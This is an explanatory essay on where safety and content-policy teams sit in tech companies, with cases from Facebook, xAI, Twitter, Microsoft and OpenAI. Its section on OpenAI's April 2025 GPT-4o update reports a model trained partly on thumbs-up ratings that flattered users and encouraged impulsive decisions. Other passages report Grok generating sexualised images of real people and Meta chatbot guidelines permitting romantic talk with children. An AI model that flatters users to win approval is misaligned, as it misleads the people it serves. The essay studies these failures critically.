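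Zuckerberg faced few consequences for overruling the staff until journalists reported on the chatbots and politicians reacted. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's guidelines allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and Meta said this text had been an error. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to AI companions while it built a new version. Written objections from Sinha and Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, are now in the court record.

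New Mexico also wants to give Meta employees a way to report concerns outside the company. According to Fortune (2026), the state asked for a court-appointed child safety monitor who would receive employees' confidential reports and could investigate Meta's internal systems for at least five years. Meta would pay for the monitor. The company called the state's focus on a single platform misguided and said the proposed requirements would infringe on parental rights and free expression.

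### xAI before the Grok images

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as what he called a safer alternative to OpenAI. In late December 2025, users of X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or underwear. The non-profit Centre for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Musk said that he was "not aware of any naked underage images" and that Grok refused illegal requests.

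Several former employees say that Musk himself wanted looser limits. The main accounts are Gold's report for CNN and *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. The Decoder also summarizes The Verge's interviews with former employees. Much of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, so the table lists the basis for each claim.

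| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, against dozens at OpenAI and other rivals | Two unnamed people (Siddiqui and colleagues) |
| xAI asked staff to accept work with sexual and disturbing content | A copy of the waiver, and two former employees (Siddiqui and colleagues) |
| xAI instructed a companion chatbot, Ani, to be jealous, possessive and sexual | Source code that the Washington Post verified (Siddiqui and colleagues) |
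| Musk promoted "user active seconds", a measure of how long people talk to Grok | Two unnamed people (Siddiqui and colleagues) |
| X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could produce illegal sexual images | Two unnamed people (Siddiqui and colleagues) |
| Musk was "really unhappy" about limits on Grok's image generator at a meeting shortly before the scandal | One unnamed person (Gold) |
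| Three staff who had worked on safety, including the head of product safety, left around the time of that meeting | Their own public posts (Gold) |
| Musk regarded safety measures as censorship | One unnamed former employee (The Decoder) |

The documents show that xAI deliberately made sexual products, but not who decided to let Grok edit photographs of real people or what Musk knew about the risk. One unnamed person told Gold that staff had raised concerns with Musk about inappropriate content in general, but none of these accounts describes him reading and rejecting a specific warning about undressing. xAI did not answer either outlet's questions about the claims.

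Poor communication between X and xAI may have mattered as much as Musk's views. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that X's safety staff found it hard to tell which xAI team to contact. According to Gold's sources, X's safety team also had little or no oversight of what Grok posted publicly. Musk controlled both organisations, but that did not give their staff a reliable way to reach each other. He would have had to settle such problems himself or appoint someone who could.

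Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who now heads the non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes Musk rather differently in a lawsuit. He alleges that Musk expected the company to carry out proper safety testing. Kim says his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's instructions, rejected Kim's proposals and fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to give a talk on safety to the company's leaders. xAI and SpaceX, which now owns it, did not immediately respond to the allegations, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

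Kim's account may be compatible with the others. His complaints ranged from discrimination to weapons of mass destruction, and Musk could want tests for weapons while disliking limits on sexual images. If Kim is right, the problem was that a manager stood between him and a chief executive who might have agreed with him. Reporting directly to the chief executive should help most in that situation.

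After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, and X said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing wherever such images were illegal. But Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher between 1 and 19 January than in the same period of December. A chief executive who watched usage closely would have seen a reason to continue.

### Access and authority

In these companies, a direct line could bring advice to the chief executive, but the result depended heavily on that person's views and attention. The same chief executive's support for safety could also be inconsistent. Zuckerberg seems to have accepted one safety recommendation and rejected another about the same chatbots within weeks. Musk took the risk of violence in Brazil seriously while his company was losing most of the people who worked on such risks.

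The sample is also biased towards failures. Most of these details became public through lawsuits, congressional hearings and unhappy former employees, as did much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's adult mode dispute. When a chief executive quietly cancels a feature on an adviser's recommendation, nobody has much reason to sue or call a journalist. These cases therefore can't show how often chief executives take advice.

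The best evidence for this arrangement comes from Twitter under Dorsey, but access and authority are hard to separate in that case. Gadde could reach Dorsey easily, but she didn't have to persuade him on most enforcement decisions because he had delegated them to her. Delegation also made his limited time less of a problem. A company could delegate decisions in the same way to an officer who reports to someone else.

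Dorsey did not delegate product decisions, though, so Twitter offers little evidence about what would happen if a safety officer had the final say over a launch. A chief executive can also take back delegated authority at any time, and a new owner does not have to continue the arrangement.

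## What happens when it sits inside the product organisation?

An office inside the product organisation works much closer to the kind of product decisions that Jack Dorsey kept for himself at Twitter. Its staff see plans early, can use the same data as the product teams, and sometimes write the safeguard themselves. The danger is that one manager sets the growth target, decides the staff's pay, and settles any dispute between them and the product teams.

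### Facebook's civic integrity team

Facebook built up its civic integrity team after the 2016 US election, when critics blamed the site for spreading false stories. Samidh Chakrabarti led the team under Guy Rosen, the vice president for integrity. It was a product team with its own engineers, and before the 2020 election it developed 63 emergency measures, which Facebook called "break the glass" measures, to slow the spread of harmful posts. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), an unfinished draft by staff of the House committee that investigated the attack.

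In one measure, Facebook's software estimated how likely a post was to break the rules on violence or hate speech, and the ranking system demoted the post in proportion. A 5% likelihood meant a 5% demotion. For violence and incitement, Facebook started this at half strength on 26 October 2020 and went to full strength three days later. A measure like this requires the software's scores, access to the ranking system and engineers who can change the settings. An adviser without any of these would have had to persuade another team to do all the work in the last weeks before an election.

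Many of the measures slowed Facebook's growth, and other parts of the company resisted them. Facebook delayed or weakened some. But the team eventually won over the sceptics, including Mark Zuckerberg, and the company had a robust set of measures in place before the vote. *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (Rosen, 2021) called the temporary measures only a small part of a strategy that began years earlier. Even so, this is the clearest success of an embedded team among the cases here.

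Early access did not always lead to action. Frances Haugen, who worked on civic misinformation at Facebook and later gave internal documents to journalists, described one failure in the House January 6th Select Committee's *Continued Interview of Frances Haugen* (2021). The civic integrity team held a launch review for about two hours every Thursday, where staff could bring half-finished projects. At one meeting, participants discussed how administrators of a removed violent group could create another with the same name, which Facebook would treat as new, with no record of violations. Haugen said they ruled out very aggressive action because it would slightly slow the growth of groups. She did not know for certain what Facebook did afterwards.

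### Fishman on engineers and cooperation

Brian Fishman, who ran Facebook's policy on terrorist organisations and hate groups, saw the team from outside. He worked in the product policy team, which wrote rules but did not build the systems that applied them. When he wanted engineers on another team to build something, he joined the meetings where they set their priorities and would "sort of hope that your voice was heard", he told the House January 6th Select Committee (*Interview of Brian Fishman*, 2022).

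Civic integrity didn't have this problem. Fishman said the great advantage of any product team is that it has "the engineers built in", because everyone at a technology company depends on engineers to get things done. But he thought a team that can build things alone has no incentive to collaborate. His general impression was that civic integrity had annoyed the people who ran recommendation systems by pushing for changes without always involving them.

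Fishman had not worked closely with the team and had not found it uncooperative himself. He told the committee's staff that he was "relaying, effectively, hearsay," and he declined to name anyone who had complained.

Internal documents do support his account of the friction. In an email to the head of News Feed, the main stream of posts that users see, Rosen acknowledged that manager's "rocky relationship" with civic integrity. The committee staff also found that civic integrity often clashed with the public policy team, which had final approval over its work. So civic integrity's engineers could build a safeguard but still needed permission, often to change parts of Facebook that other teams ran.

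It is harder to say whether the engineers caused the friction. A team that asks its colleagues to accept slower growth will probably be unpopular however it asks. Fishman's explanation may be right, but without engineers the civic integrity team might have had the same arguments and lost more of them.

Chakrabarti's performance review shows how the person who sets an adviser's goals can affect the advice. Rosen, who rated him, wrote that Chakrabarti needed "zero drama" in his work with other teams to meet expectations. Chakrabarti took this as a thinly veiled attempt to stop him from raising dissenting views, and said Rosen used the same tactic on others. An adviser whose job includes telling colleagues that their plans are harmful can't avoid all drama, although a manager can reasonably ask a subordinate to get along with colleagues.

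### The break-up in December 2020

Rosen announced on 2 December 2020 that Facebook would split the civic integrity team's work among separate teams. One would work on long-term responses to fake accounts and other harms, another would build tools, and another would watch for problems and respond to them. About 300 people moved into a larger organisation called Central Integrity, according to Heath's *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions*, a report for The Information based on internal memos.

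The company said it wanted to make its integrity work more effective and spread what civic integrity had learned to the rest of the organisation. Rosen told TIME that Facebook had not disbanded the team but integrated it, so that methods developed for elections could also help with subjects such as health. The committee staff found that managers had been discussing proposals since the summer and that Chakrabarti had commented on them, so the reorganisation was not a sudden reaction to the election.

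Rosen was in charge before and after, so the top of the reporting line barely changed, but the staff lost a shared team and a head whose main job was to argue for their work. In *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (Hendrix, 2022), Haugen said that she got a new boss and spent months working out how to regain credibility in a new part of the company. The reorganisation was supposed to remove friction, but she said she took it as a sign that Facebook's leaders would no longer protect the people trying to change the company, and she contacted a Wall Street Journal reporter that same day.

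Meanwhile, groups using the slogan "Stop the Steal" were spreading the false claim that Donald Trump had won the election. Facebook counted 321 such groups by the end of November and had acted against 43 of them. Chakrabarti proposed a working group to study the problem, which he thought could be as serious for the company as Russian interference in 2016. By his account, Rosen refused because even studying it would "create momentum and expectation for action".

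Fishman told the committee that many people sincerely believed such claims, and that he thought banning them would have silenced a huge part of the American right. That is a serious argument against removing the posts, but a much weaker one against finding out how they spread.

Facebook was also withdrawing at least 34 of the 63 emergency measures. Staff turned off three early by mistake, including one that froze comments in groups with a lot of hateful and violent speech. The company decided not to turn them back on, because the error was "not likely to be obvious" and correcting it wasn't "worth the risk".

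Nobody can show that a surviving civic integrity team would have changed what happened on 6 January 2021. Facebook had begun withdrawing some measures before it announced the reorganisation, and it had no rule against false claims that an election was stolen. The committee staff put more weight on executives' fear of angering Republicans than on the pursuit of growth. Fishman had no strong view on whether the break-up was a good idea.

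Election work later got less attention from Zuckerberg. In 2022, about 60 people at Meta, formerly Facebook, worked mainly on elections, and they met with a different executive, according to a New York Times report quoted by Election Law Blog. Zuckerberg had met regularly with the 2020 election team, which drew more than 300 people from across the company. In August 2022, Chakrabarti complained that Meta's plans for that year's elections did not mention any temporary changes to ranking, which he called "a big step backwards from 2020", according to Accountable Tech's *Facebook Election Backsliding*. He was criticising a company that had dissolved his team, but his engineers had been able to build the measures he found missing.

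### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team worked inside the company's AI organisation, where it helped product teams turn the general principles written by Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI into designs. A former employee quoted in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* said product staff would read the principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team also wrote rules where none existed and designed Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagined how a product might harm people.

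In 2020 the team had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022 Microsoft cut it to about seven and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, explained why in a meeting, and Platformer obtained a recording. He said that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were putting very high pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. One employee asked him to reconsider because of the team's concern about harm to society. Montgomery said he didn't think he would, since "the pressures remain the same".

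Microsoft had a lot to gain from speed. It told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. The manager above the ethics staff was responsible for moving quickly and also decided how many of them to keep, so nobody needed to overrule the team on any particular product.

Montgomery also assured the staff that the team was not going away but "evolving", with more of the work moving into individual product teams. That is the standard argument for embedding, and he used it to shrink a team that was already in the AI organisation. When Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in 2022, it similarly said that teams for specific issues would work better than one general team, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*.

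On 6 March 2023, Microsoft told the remaining employees that it was eliminating their team as part of 10,000 job cuts across the company. Microsoft said that the Office of Responsible AI remained, and that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI there and in the product teams. Platformer gives no figures for this increase. Fortune's *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (2023) said the cut could easily be read as the removal of "bothersome friction". Montgomery's recorded comments support that reading for October, but they can't prove what he or his superiors were thinking five months later.

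A dispute over Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, gives a better idea of what the team could achieve. When the team tested the tool in 2022, entering only an artist's name and a medium such as "painting" produced images that testers could hardly tell from the artist's own work. The team warned in a memo that this could hurt artists and damage Microsoft's brand. It suggested blocking the names of living artists, or creating a marketplace that would sell an artist's work when users searched for their name.

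Employees said Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a few countries. Microsoft said it modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts may be true. The team found the problem early enough for Microsoft to change something, but could not get the stronger fixes it had asked for.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions in some conversations. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an unusually detailed explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

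The problem began in training. At one stage, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory, and used more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

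Suppose, for example, that flattery lowers an answer's score on the main signal by 2 points but raises its user rating by 3. If user ratings have half the weight of the main signal, flattery lowers the total by 0.5. If both have the same weight, flattery raises the total by 1, so training encourages it even if no one decided that the model should flatter people.

OpenAI then put the new version through its usual checks.

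| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on fixed sets of questions | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether answers seemed helpful, respectful and in line with OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide | Presumably passed, since a failure could block the launch |
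| A/B test with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly report it either, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Employees described stronger concerns in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). A member of the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had told colleagues that this version felt off. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If these accounts are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its own explanation suggests.

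According to the same investigation, engineers had made many candidate versions, and OpenAI tried a handful of the best on users in the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it the next day. Daily and weekly return rates had by then become an important measure for the product team.

OpenAI had to choose between good numbers and the testers' impressions. It launched the update because of what it called "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". The decision was understandable, because testers often find new models odd, and a company that stopped every launch that felt wrong to them would release very little. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, points out that it can be hard to tell what is wrong with a strange model, and that relying on such judgements feels risky when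 the other signals look good.

But the good numbers were less independent than they looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then counted those ratings in its A/B test. A model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well on that test. Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, argued in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company hadn't run the right tests. Anthropic, a competitor, had already developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

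OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. Its first public explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI then changed its launch rule. Before April, safety tests for certain harms could block a launch, while OpenAI mostly used its measurements of problems such as deception and hallucination (making up facts) to track progress. It promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a rough measurement or the testers' judgement. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to have someone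 explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch.

The new rule gives expert testers much more influence, because their judgement can now be sufficient grounds for delaying a launch. Before, they had to persuade whoever was looking at the numbers. OpenAI still decides when the judgement is serious enough, though, and neither its explanation nor the New York Times investigation reports a launch that the rule has stopped.

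Pressure to increase usage also continued. The version OpenAI restored in April was also too sycophantic, as Sam Altman acknowledged, but it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. In August the company released GPT-5, which experts found safer but some users found cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. One of his goals was to raise the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

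Neither account says which executive the Model Behavior team reported to, so the case can't show whether a different reporting line would have helped. The testers were involved before the launch, noticed that something was wrong and told their colleagues, but they had no result that counted as much as the A/B test.

### Which advice gets through

Embedded teams seem to do best when they can build a safeguard themselves and executives already fear the problem. Facebook accepted dozens of measures that slowed its growth because it wanted to avoid another scandal like that of 2016. Once the 2020 election had passed without one, the measures became much harder to defend. Staff were able to restore them within hours of the attack on the Capitol because the systems already existed.

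One such measure, Facebook's daily limit on how many people a user could invite to a group, shows why this kind of advice can lose. In February 2021 the company's growth team "urgently" asked for the removal of all the emergency measures on groups. An internal assessment found that lower limits had cut confirmed invitations by 16% to 29% and new memberships by 3% to 5%, with no statistically significant effect on the outcomes considered most important. The evidence for the limit was anecdotal: it had slowed 400 people who were inviting others to the first Stop the Steal group on 4 November, and 250 the next day. Facebook decided to keep the limit for emergencies only.

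That decision may have been wrong, but it followed from the evidence the company had chosen to collect. The reduction in growth appeared as a precise percentage, while the benefit depended on rare events that would barely affect an average across all groups. OpenAI's testers were at a similar disadvantage when they argued from a feeling against the results of a preference test.

However, an embedded team can evidently make some safeguards last even when they hinder growth, especially if it can adjust them to catch fewer harmless posts. Facebook permanently stopped recommending political and civic groups, as well as groups less than 21 days old, though both changes presumably made it harder for groups to gain members. It also kept a stricter demotion of probable hate speech, after raising how confident its software had to be before acting.

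Advice to drop a selling point, delay a launch or investigate an unmeasured problem did worse in all three companies. Turning a concern about an unmeasured problem into a launch test before the test is needed may help. In April 2025, OpenAI already had researchers studying emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but it had not yet made their work part of the checks a new model had to pass.

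## What happens when the people who write the rules also lobby governments?

Facebook's civic integrity team could build its own safeguards, but it needed approval from the public policy team, which lobbied governments. Joel Kaplan, a former official in George W. Bush's administration, ran public policy, and the head of content policy reported to him. He was therefore responsible for both the rules on what people could post and the company's relations with politicians who used the platform.

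These jobs conflict because applying rules evenly requires ignoring who wrote a post, which a lobbyist can't do. Suppose moderators find that a senator's post breaks a rule in the same week that the senator's committee is drafting a law about the company. Removing the post could lose the company a vote, a risk it wouldn't face if a stranger had written the same post. A manager responsible for both jobs may make an exception for the senator, even without sympathy for the senator's party, and after enough exceptions the rule applies mainly to people who can't retaliate.

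Combining the jobs also has advantages. Lobbyists hear early about new laws, and local policy staff may know that a harmless-looking phrase is a threat in their country. Rule-writers need this knowledge, and most of the disagreement at Facebook was about whether the people who supplied it should also be able to block decisions.

### The December 2020 memo

The most detailed inside account is *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a memo that a departing Facebook data scientist posted for colleagues in December 2020. Frances Haugen's lawyers later gave it to Congress along with other documents.

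According to the author, staff routinely asked the public policy and communications teams for input when they enforced rules, drafted new ones or designed algorithms. Significant launches in News Feed, the news section and recommendations went through a review that included public policy. The author wrote that the two teams "often block changes when they see that they could harm powerful political actors". If that is right, public policy formally had only a right to be consulted, but in practice it could often veto changes.

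Facebook could also help a politician or publisher without changing any rule. Outside fact-checkers rated posts, but Facebook decided which posts counted as opinion and were therefore exempt from fact-checking. It also defined who was a "politician" and what was "newsworthy", and could make one-off exceptions.

The author's main examples concern "repeat offenders", publishers that faced penalties because fact-checkers had rated several of their posts false. In early 2020, public policy staff asked for reviews of several of these designations, and Facebook overturned many of them. Most requests concerned large conservative publishers, including Breitbart, PragerU, Charlie Kirk, and Diamond and Silk. In one request, staff described the publisher as "extremely sensitive" and noted that it had readily gone public with claims of conservative bias at Facebook.

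The number of conservative publishers on the list doesn't prove favouritism. They may have received more false ratings than other publishers or appealed more often, and the author doesn't count either. Some of the ratings may also have been wrong. The written reasons are better evidence, because a publisher's willingness to complain publicly has nothing to do with whether its posts were false.

In 2019, Facebook labelled a video in which Live Action, an anti-abortion group, claimed that abortion is never medically necessary. Health Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, had rated the claim false. After Republican senators complained, Facebook told the International Fact-Checking Network, which oversees fact-checkers, that the people behind the rating had ties to advocacy groups. It also exempted the video from fact-checking under a draft policy that it never formally released. The network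 upheld the rating but found that the fact-checkers should have disclosed their ties. Facebook's complaint about the procedure was therefore reasonable, but the exemption apparently remained after the network's ruling.

In July 2020 Facebook abandoned changes to how it recommended groups. The internal explanation was that some political accounts would notice that their reach had dropped and might accuse Facebook of bias, or of "shadow-banning" (secretly hiding their posts), during the election campaign. The author calls this a veto but does not say who made it. Someone with no lobbying duties might also have hesitated to reduce the reach of political publishers four months before an election. But the explanation was about possible accusations and did not cover whether the changes would improve recommendations.

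In August 2020, the Wall Street Journal reported that Ankhi Das, Facebook's head of public policy in India, had opposed naming the politician T. Raja Singh a "dangerous individual", which would have removed him from the platform for hate speech. This is the strongest of the examples because Facebook itself confirmed that Das had raised concerns about the political fallout, though a spokesman said her opposition "wasn't the sole factor".

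BuzzFeed News interviewed 14 current and former employees and similarly concluded that Kaplan's team had obstructed moderation decisions and product launches, and had intervened for popular conservatives who broke the rules.

### What the integrity staff wanted

The author quotes several colleagues who had already made the same complaint. In June 2020, a lead on the civic integrity team wrote that Facebook was forcing policy staff to "simultaneously optimize for two goals". They had to apply Mark Zuckerberg's principles on speech consistently while planning for how governments would react. Another employee had heard from many people in content policy who felt pressure to make recommendations that suited policymakers, and who blamed the shared reporting line. The employee wanted to make content policy an independent organisation.

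Alex Stamos, who had been Facebook's chief security officer, made a similar argument in May 2020. He wrote that it is very hard to base decisions on abstract principles when you are also judged on keeping politicians from regulating or investigating the company. He thought the problem was worse outside the United States, where local policy heads generally came from the ruling party and rarely from disadvantaged ethnic groups, religions or castes. He wanted different vice presidents to represent the two interests, and hoped the one arguing for principle would win more than half the time.

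His proposal would have made the disagreement visible to a more senior executive, though it would not have removed politics from the decision. When one manager weighs both interests alone, the manager's superiors may not learn that there was a disagreement.

A second note by the same author, on a ranking method called de-amplification, suggests that staff sometimes designed worse safeguards because they could not get permission for better ones. Facebook's software scored each post roughly as follows:

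score = *a* × (upstream + *b* × downstream)

Here "upstream" is the predicted engagement of the person who sees the post, and "downstream" is the further engagement if that person shares it. An ordinary demotion lowers *a*, which reduces the whole score, while de-amplification lowers only *b*, the weight on sharing. Suppose two equally misleading posts both score 10 when *a* and *b* are 1. One has 4 points upstream and 6 downstream, and the other has all 10 upstream. Halving *a* reduces both scores to 5. Halving *b* reduces the first score to 7 and leaves the second at 10.

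The author argued that de-amplification was an inefficient way to reduce misinformation, because Facebook would lose more engagement for the same benefit than if it simply demoted misinformation more strongly. The author guessed that teams used de-amplification because they struggled to get approval for stronger demotion. Teams could present de-amplification as a way to show users what they valued, then choose which versions to launch by how much harmful content each removed.

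A colleague who had worked on the method couldn't disagree with much of this and called the method a compromise between the possible and the ideal. Another said stronger demotions were not always an option because Facebook's software was bad at detecting misinformation. The note doesn't identify which team refused sign-off, so public policy may not have been responsible.

### The proposed firewall

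The memo proposed a firewall between content policy and the teams that deal with outsiders. Facebook would enforce its existing rules without input from public policy or communications. Public policy staff would still manage relationships with politicians and explain decisions to them, but would not make the decisions. According to the memo, Facebook already separated enforcement this way for its advertising policy, and newspapers in major democracies usually keep business staff out of editorial decisions.

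An earlier internal memo, from September 2020, had also asked for a firewall, according to *Employees pleaded with Facebook to stop letting politicians bend rules*, a Financial Times article published in the Irish Times. The memo's author wrote that some directors wanted to formally exclude political considerations from these decisions, and pointed to Twitter and Google as companies with more distinct safety teams. Facebook declined to say what had come of any discussions about a separation.

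The advertising comparison shows that Facebook could run such a system, but also that a firewall around enforcement does not protect the writing of the rules. Anchorage Daily News' *How conservatives learned to wield power inside Facebook* (2020) reported that the company's fear of alienating conservatives had affected its advertising policies for the 2020 election. Even if moderators apply a rule evenly, lobbyists may already have helped to write it in a politician's favour.

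A firewall also wouldn't bind the chief executive. The author complained that senior executives, sometimes including Zuckerberg, made the final decision on whether prominent posts broke a written rule. Donald Trump's posts in 2020 were an example. In Tech Policy Press' *One Man's Outsized Influence on Facebook*, the journalist Benjamin Wofford called Facebook's response to Trump's "when the looting starts, the shooting starts" post a perfect illustration of Kaplan's quiet importance. Even without a formal role in such decisions, Kaplan could still have advised Zuckerberg, as any senior executive can.

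Facebook had recently created an Oversight Board, an external body that makes binding decisions about individual posts. The author expected the board to have little effect on these problems because it had no authority over ranking changes or who counted as a repeat offender. One colleague replied that Facebook should give the board those powers and perhaps let an outside body write the rules. That would go much further than a firewall because it would limit Zuckerberg as well as the lobbyists.

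### Facebook's defence

Facebook denied that its public policy team had special influence. Spokesman Corey Chambliss said the team was "just one of many groups consulted" and that its view was important for understanding local context, but that no team's opinion counted for more than another's. Business Insider's *A 'lobbyist who has to make the president happy'* (2021) cites Politico for this statement. Another spokesman, Joe Osborne, told Business Insider that critics were recycling "conspiracy theories about the influence of one person" and that people with different expertise contributed to every big decision.

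According to The Irish Times, Kaplan had told the Washington Post that he always wanted Facebook to treat publishers fairly whatever their politics, and that no whitelist had ever exempted publishers from the misinformation rules. The whitelist denial is compatible with the repeat-offender cases if Facebook decided each exemption separately. Facebook did have a system called cross-check, which sometimes shielded prominent users from enforcement. It was supposed to prevent mistaken removals, but it grew to cover millions of users, and Facebook said in 2021 that it was phasing out the exemptions.

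A former executive told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg wanted "unimpeachable neutrality". Employees heard that this mattered especially with American political groups, because favouring one might count as an illegal in-kind donation. Under that approach, a policy team protects the company's neutrality by checking how a change affects each party. A former integrity employee thought the approach often had the opposite effect, because leaders cared more about not appearing biased than about not being biased.

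The most practical defence, from an internal explanation quoted in the memo, is that public policy staff helped with translation, the social and political context of a post, and the regulatory risks of different decisions. The author replied that an independent team could provide the first two, as well as advice on what the law requires. That seems right for legal advice, since a lawyer can say whether a court could order a removal. It is harder to replace a lobbyist's judgement of whether a government will block the whole service over one post, because that depends on knowing the officials involved. Still, a company can ask a lobbyist for that judgement and have someone else decide what to do about the post.

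Several colleagues disagreed with the author in comments below the memo, including one who thought the author had ignored freedom of expression. This employee thought people on the left and right were pushing Facebook to remove more and more speech, and doubted that outside fact-checkers were free of political motives. The employee also thought it contradictory to complain about executives intervening while asking Facebook to be more opinionated. The author conceded that the argument might not be fully coherent, but said an organisation can have opinions and still be non-partisan, citing the Financial Times and The Economist.

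That objection concerns how strict the rules should be, which a firewall would not settle. A company could adopt very permissive rules and still apply them equally to senators and ordinary users. But in practice, strictness and political influence were hard to separate, since many of the staff who wanted less political influence also wanted more enforcement. Washington Examiner's *Facebook employees pushed for greater censorship of conservative publishers, documents show* presents similar internal debates as a campaign against right-wing publishers. Even in that account, management resisted partly because it feared a political backlash.

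Another colleague thought the author was probably right on every point but worried that the changes "could hasten our own demise". Governments might ban, tax or break up a company that stopped accommodating them, ending whatever good it did. The author asked whether anyone had evidence that doing the right thing was bad for a company's survival. Nobody in the discussion offered any, but the author had no evidence for the opposite either. This is a difficulty for the firewall, because accommodating a government may bring large benefits, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

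The examples also come from someone who wanted to change the system. Judging how much influence the public policy team had would require knowing how often it objected and lost. Facebook sometimes acted against powerful conservatives, for example when it removed Trump's claim that Covid-19 was less lethal than flu. The memo is good evidence that political considerations affected some decisions, but not of how many they affected.

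### Twitter's separate chains

One commenter pointed out that Twitter separated public policy from content policy "in terms of reporting chain", and that Facebook had chosen not to. According to Business Insider, Politico also reported that Twitter had a firewall between the two teams and that Google's two teams answered to different senior executives.

At Twitter, the two teams had their own managers, as the commenter said, but both reported up to Vijaya Gadde, one step below the chief executive. Twitter's *Our company* page in August 2020 described her as the lead for legal, public policy, and trust and safety, and Twitter still used that description in May 2022. Like Kaplan, she therefore had to both apply the rules evenly and keep governments content.

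Gadde was a lawyer, though, and lobbying was only one of her responsibilities. She also had the final say on enforcement. Twitter banned political advertising in 2019 and suspended Trump in January 2021, so her combined job did not prevent the company from angering politicians. Her background and Jack Dorsey's willingness to delegate to her may each explain some of the difference from Facebook. The separate managers below her probably helped too, because a content specialist could at least finish a recommendation before someone with lobbying duties saw it.

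Facebook could have copied this structure and still had the same disputes if Kaplan had been the executive at the top. To keep rule-writing and lobbying separate at every level below the chief executive, as Stamos proposed, a company needs a different executive for each, both reporting to the chief executive.

### Meta since January 2025

Meta moved further from separating rule-writing from lobbying in January 2025, when Kaplan replaced Nick Clegg as head of global affairs. Within days, Kaplan announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users. It would also drop some content rules that restricted discussion of subjects such as immigration and gender. The repeat-offender penalties depended on fact-checkers' ratings, so ending the programme removed the basis for those penalties in the United States.

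Meta said the changes corrected rules that had removed too much legitimate speech. The changes also suited Trump, who was about to return to the presidency and had accused Facebook of bias for years. When the company's chief lobbyist announces new content rules, outsiders can't tell how much they reflect a sincere change of principle and how much they are a political concession.

Monika Bickert, Meta's longtime head of content policy, announced in March 2026 that she would leave to teach at Harvard Law School. She planned to stay until August and work on the transition with Kevin Martin, who oversees Meta's global policy team, according to CNA's *Meta's longtime content policy chief Bickert leaving to teach at Harvard*. That arrangement suggests that the content rules were still close to public policy, though the article does not say whom she reported to.

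Kaplan's departure became public in October 2026. He had built Facebook's US policy team from scratch (Allen, 2026, *Joel Kaplan leaving Meta after 15 years as policy chief*). A company spokesperson confirmed he will leave in 2027, according to Law360's *Meta Policy Chief To Leave After 15 Years*. Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president and vice chairman, is taking over external affairs, and chief legal officer C.J. Mahoney is expected to take on policy duties. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Joel Kaplan Plans 2027 Exit as Powell McCormick Adds External Affairs* (2026) attributes the plan for Mahoney to Axios.

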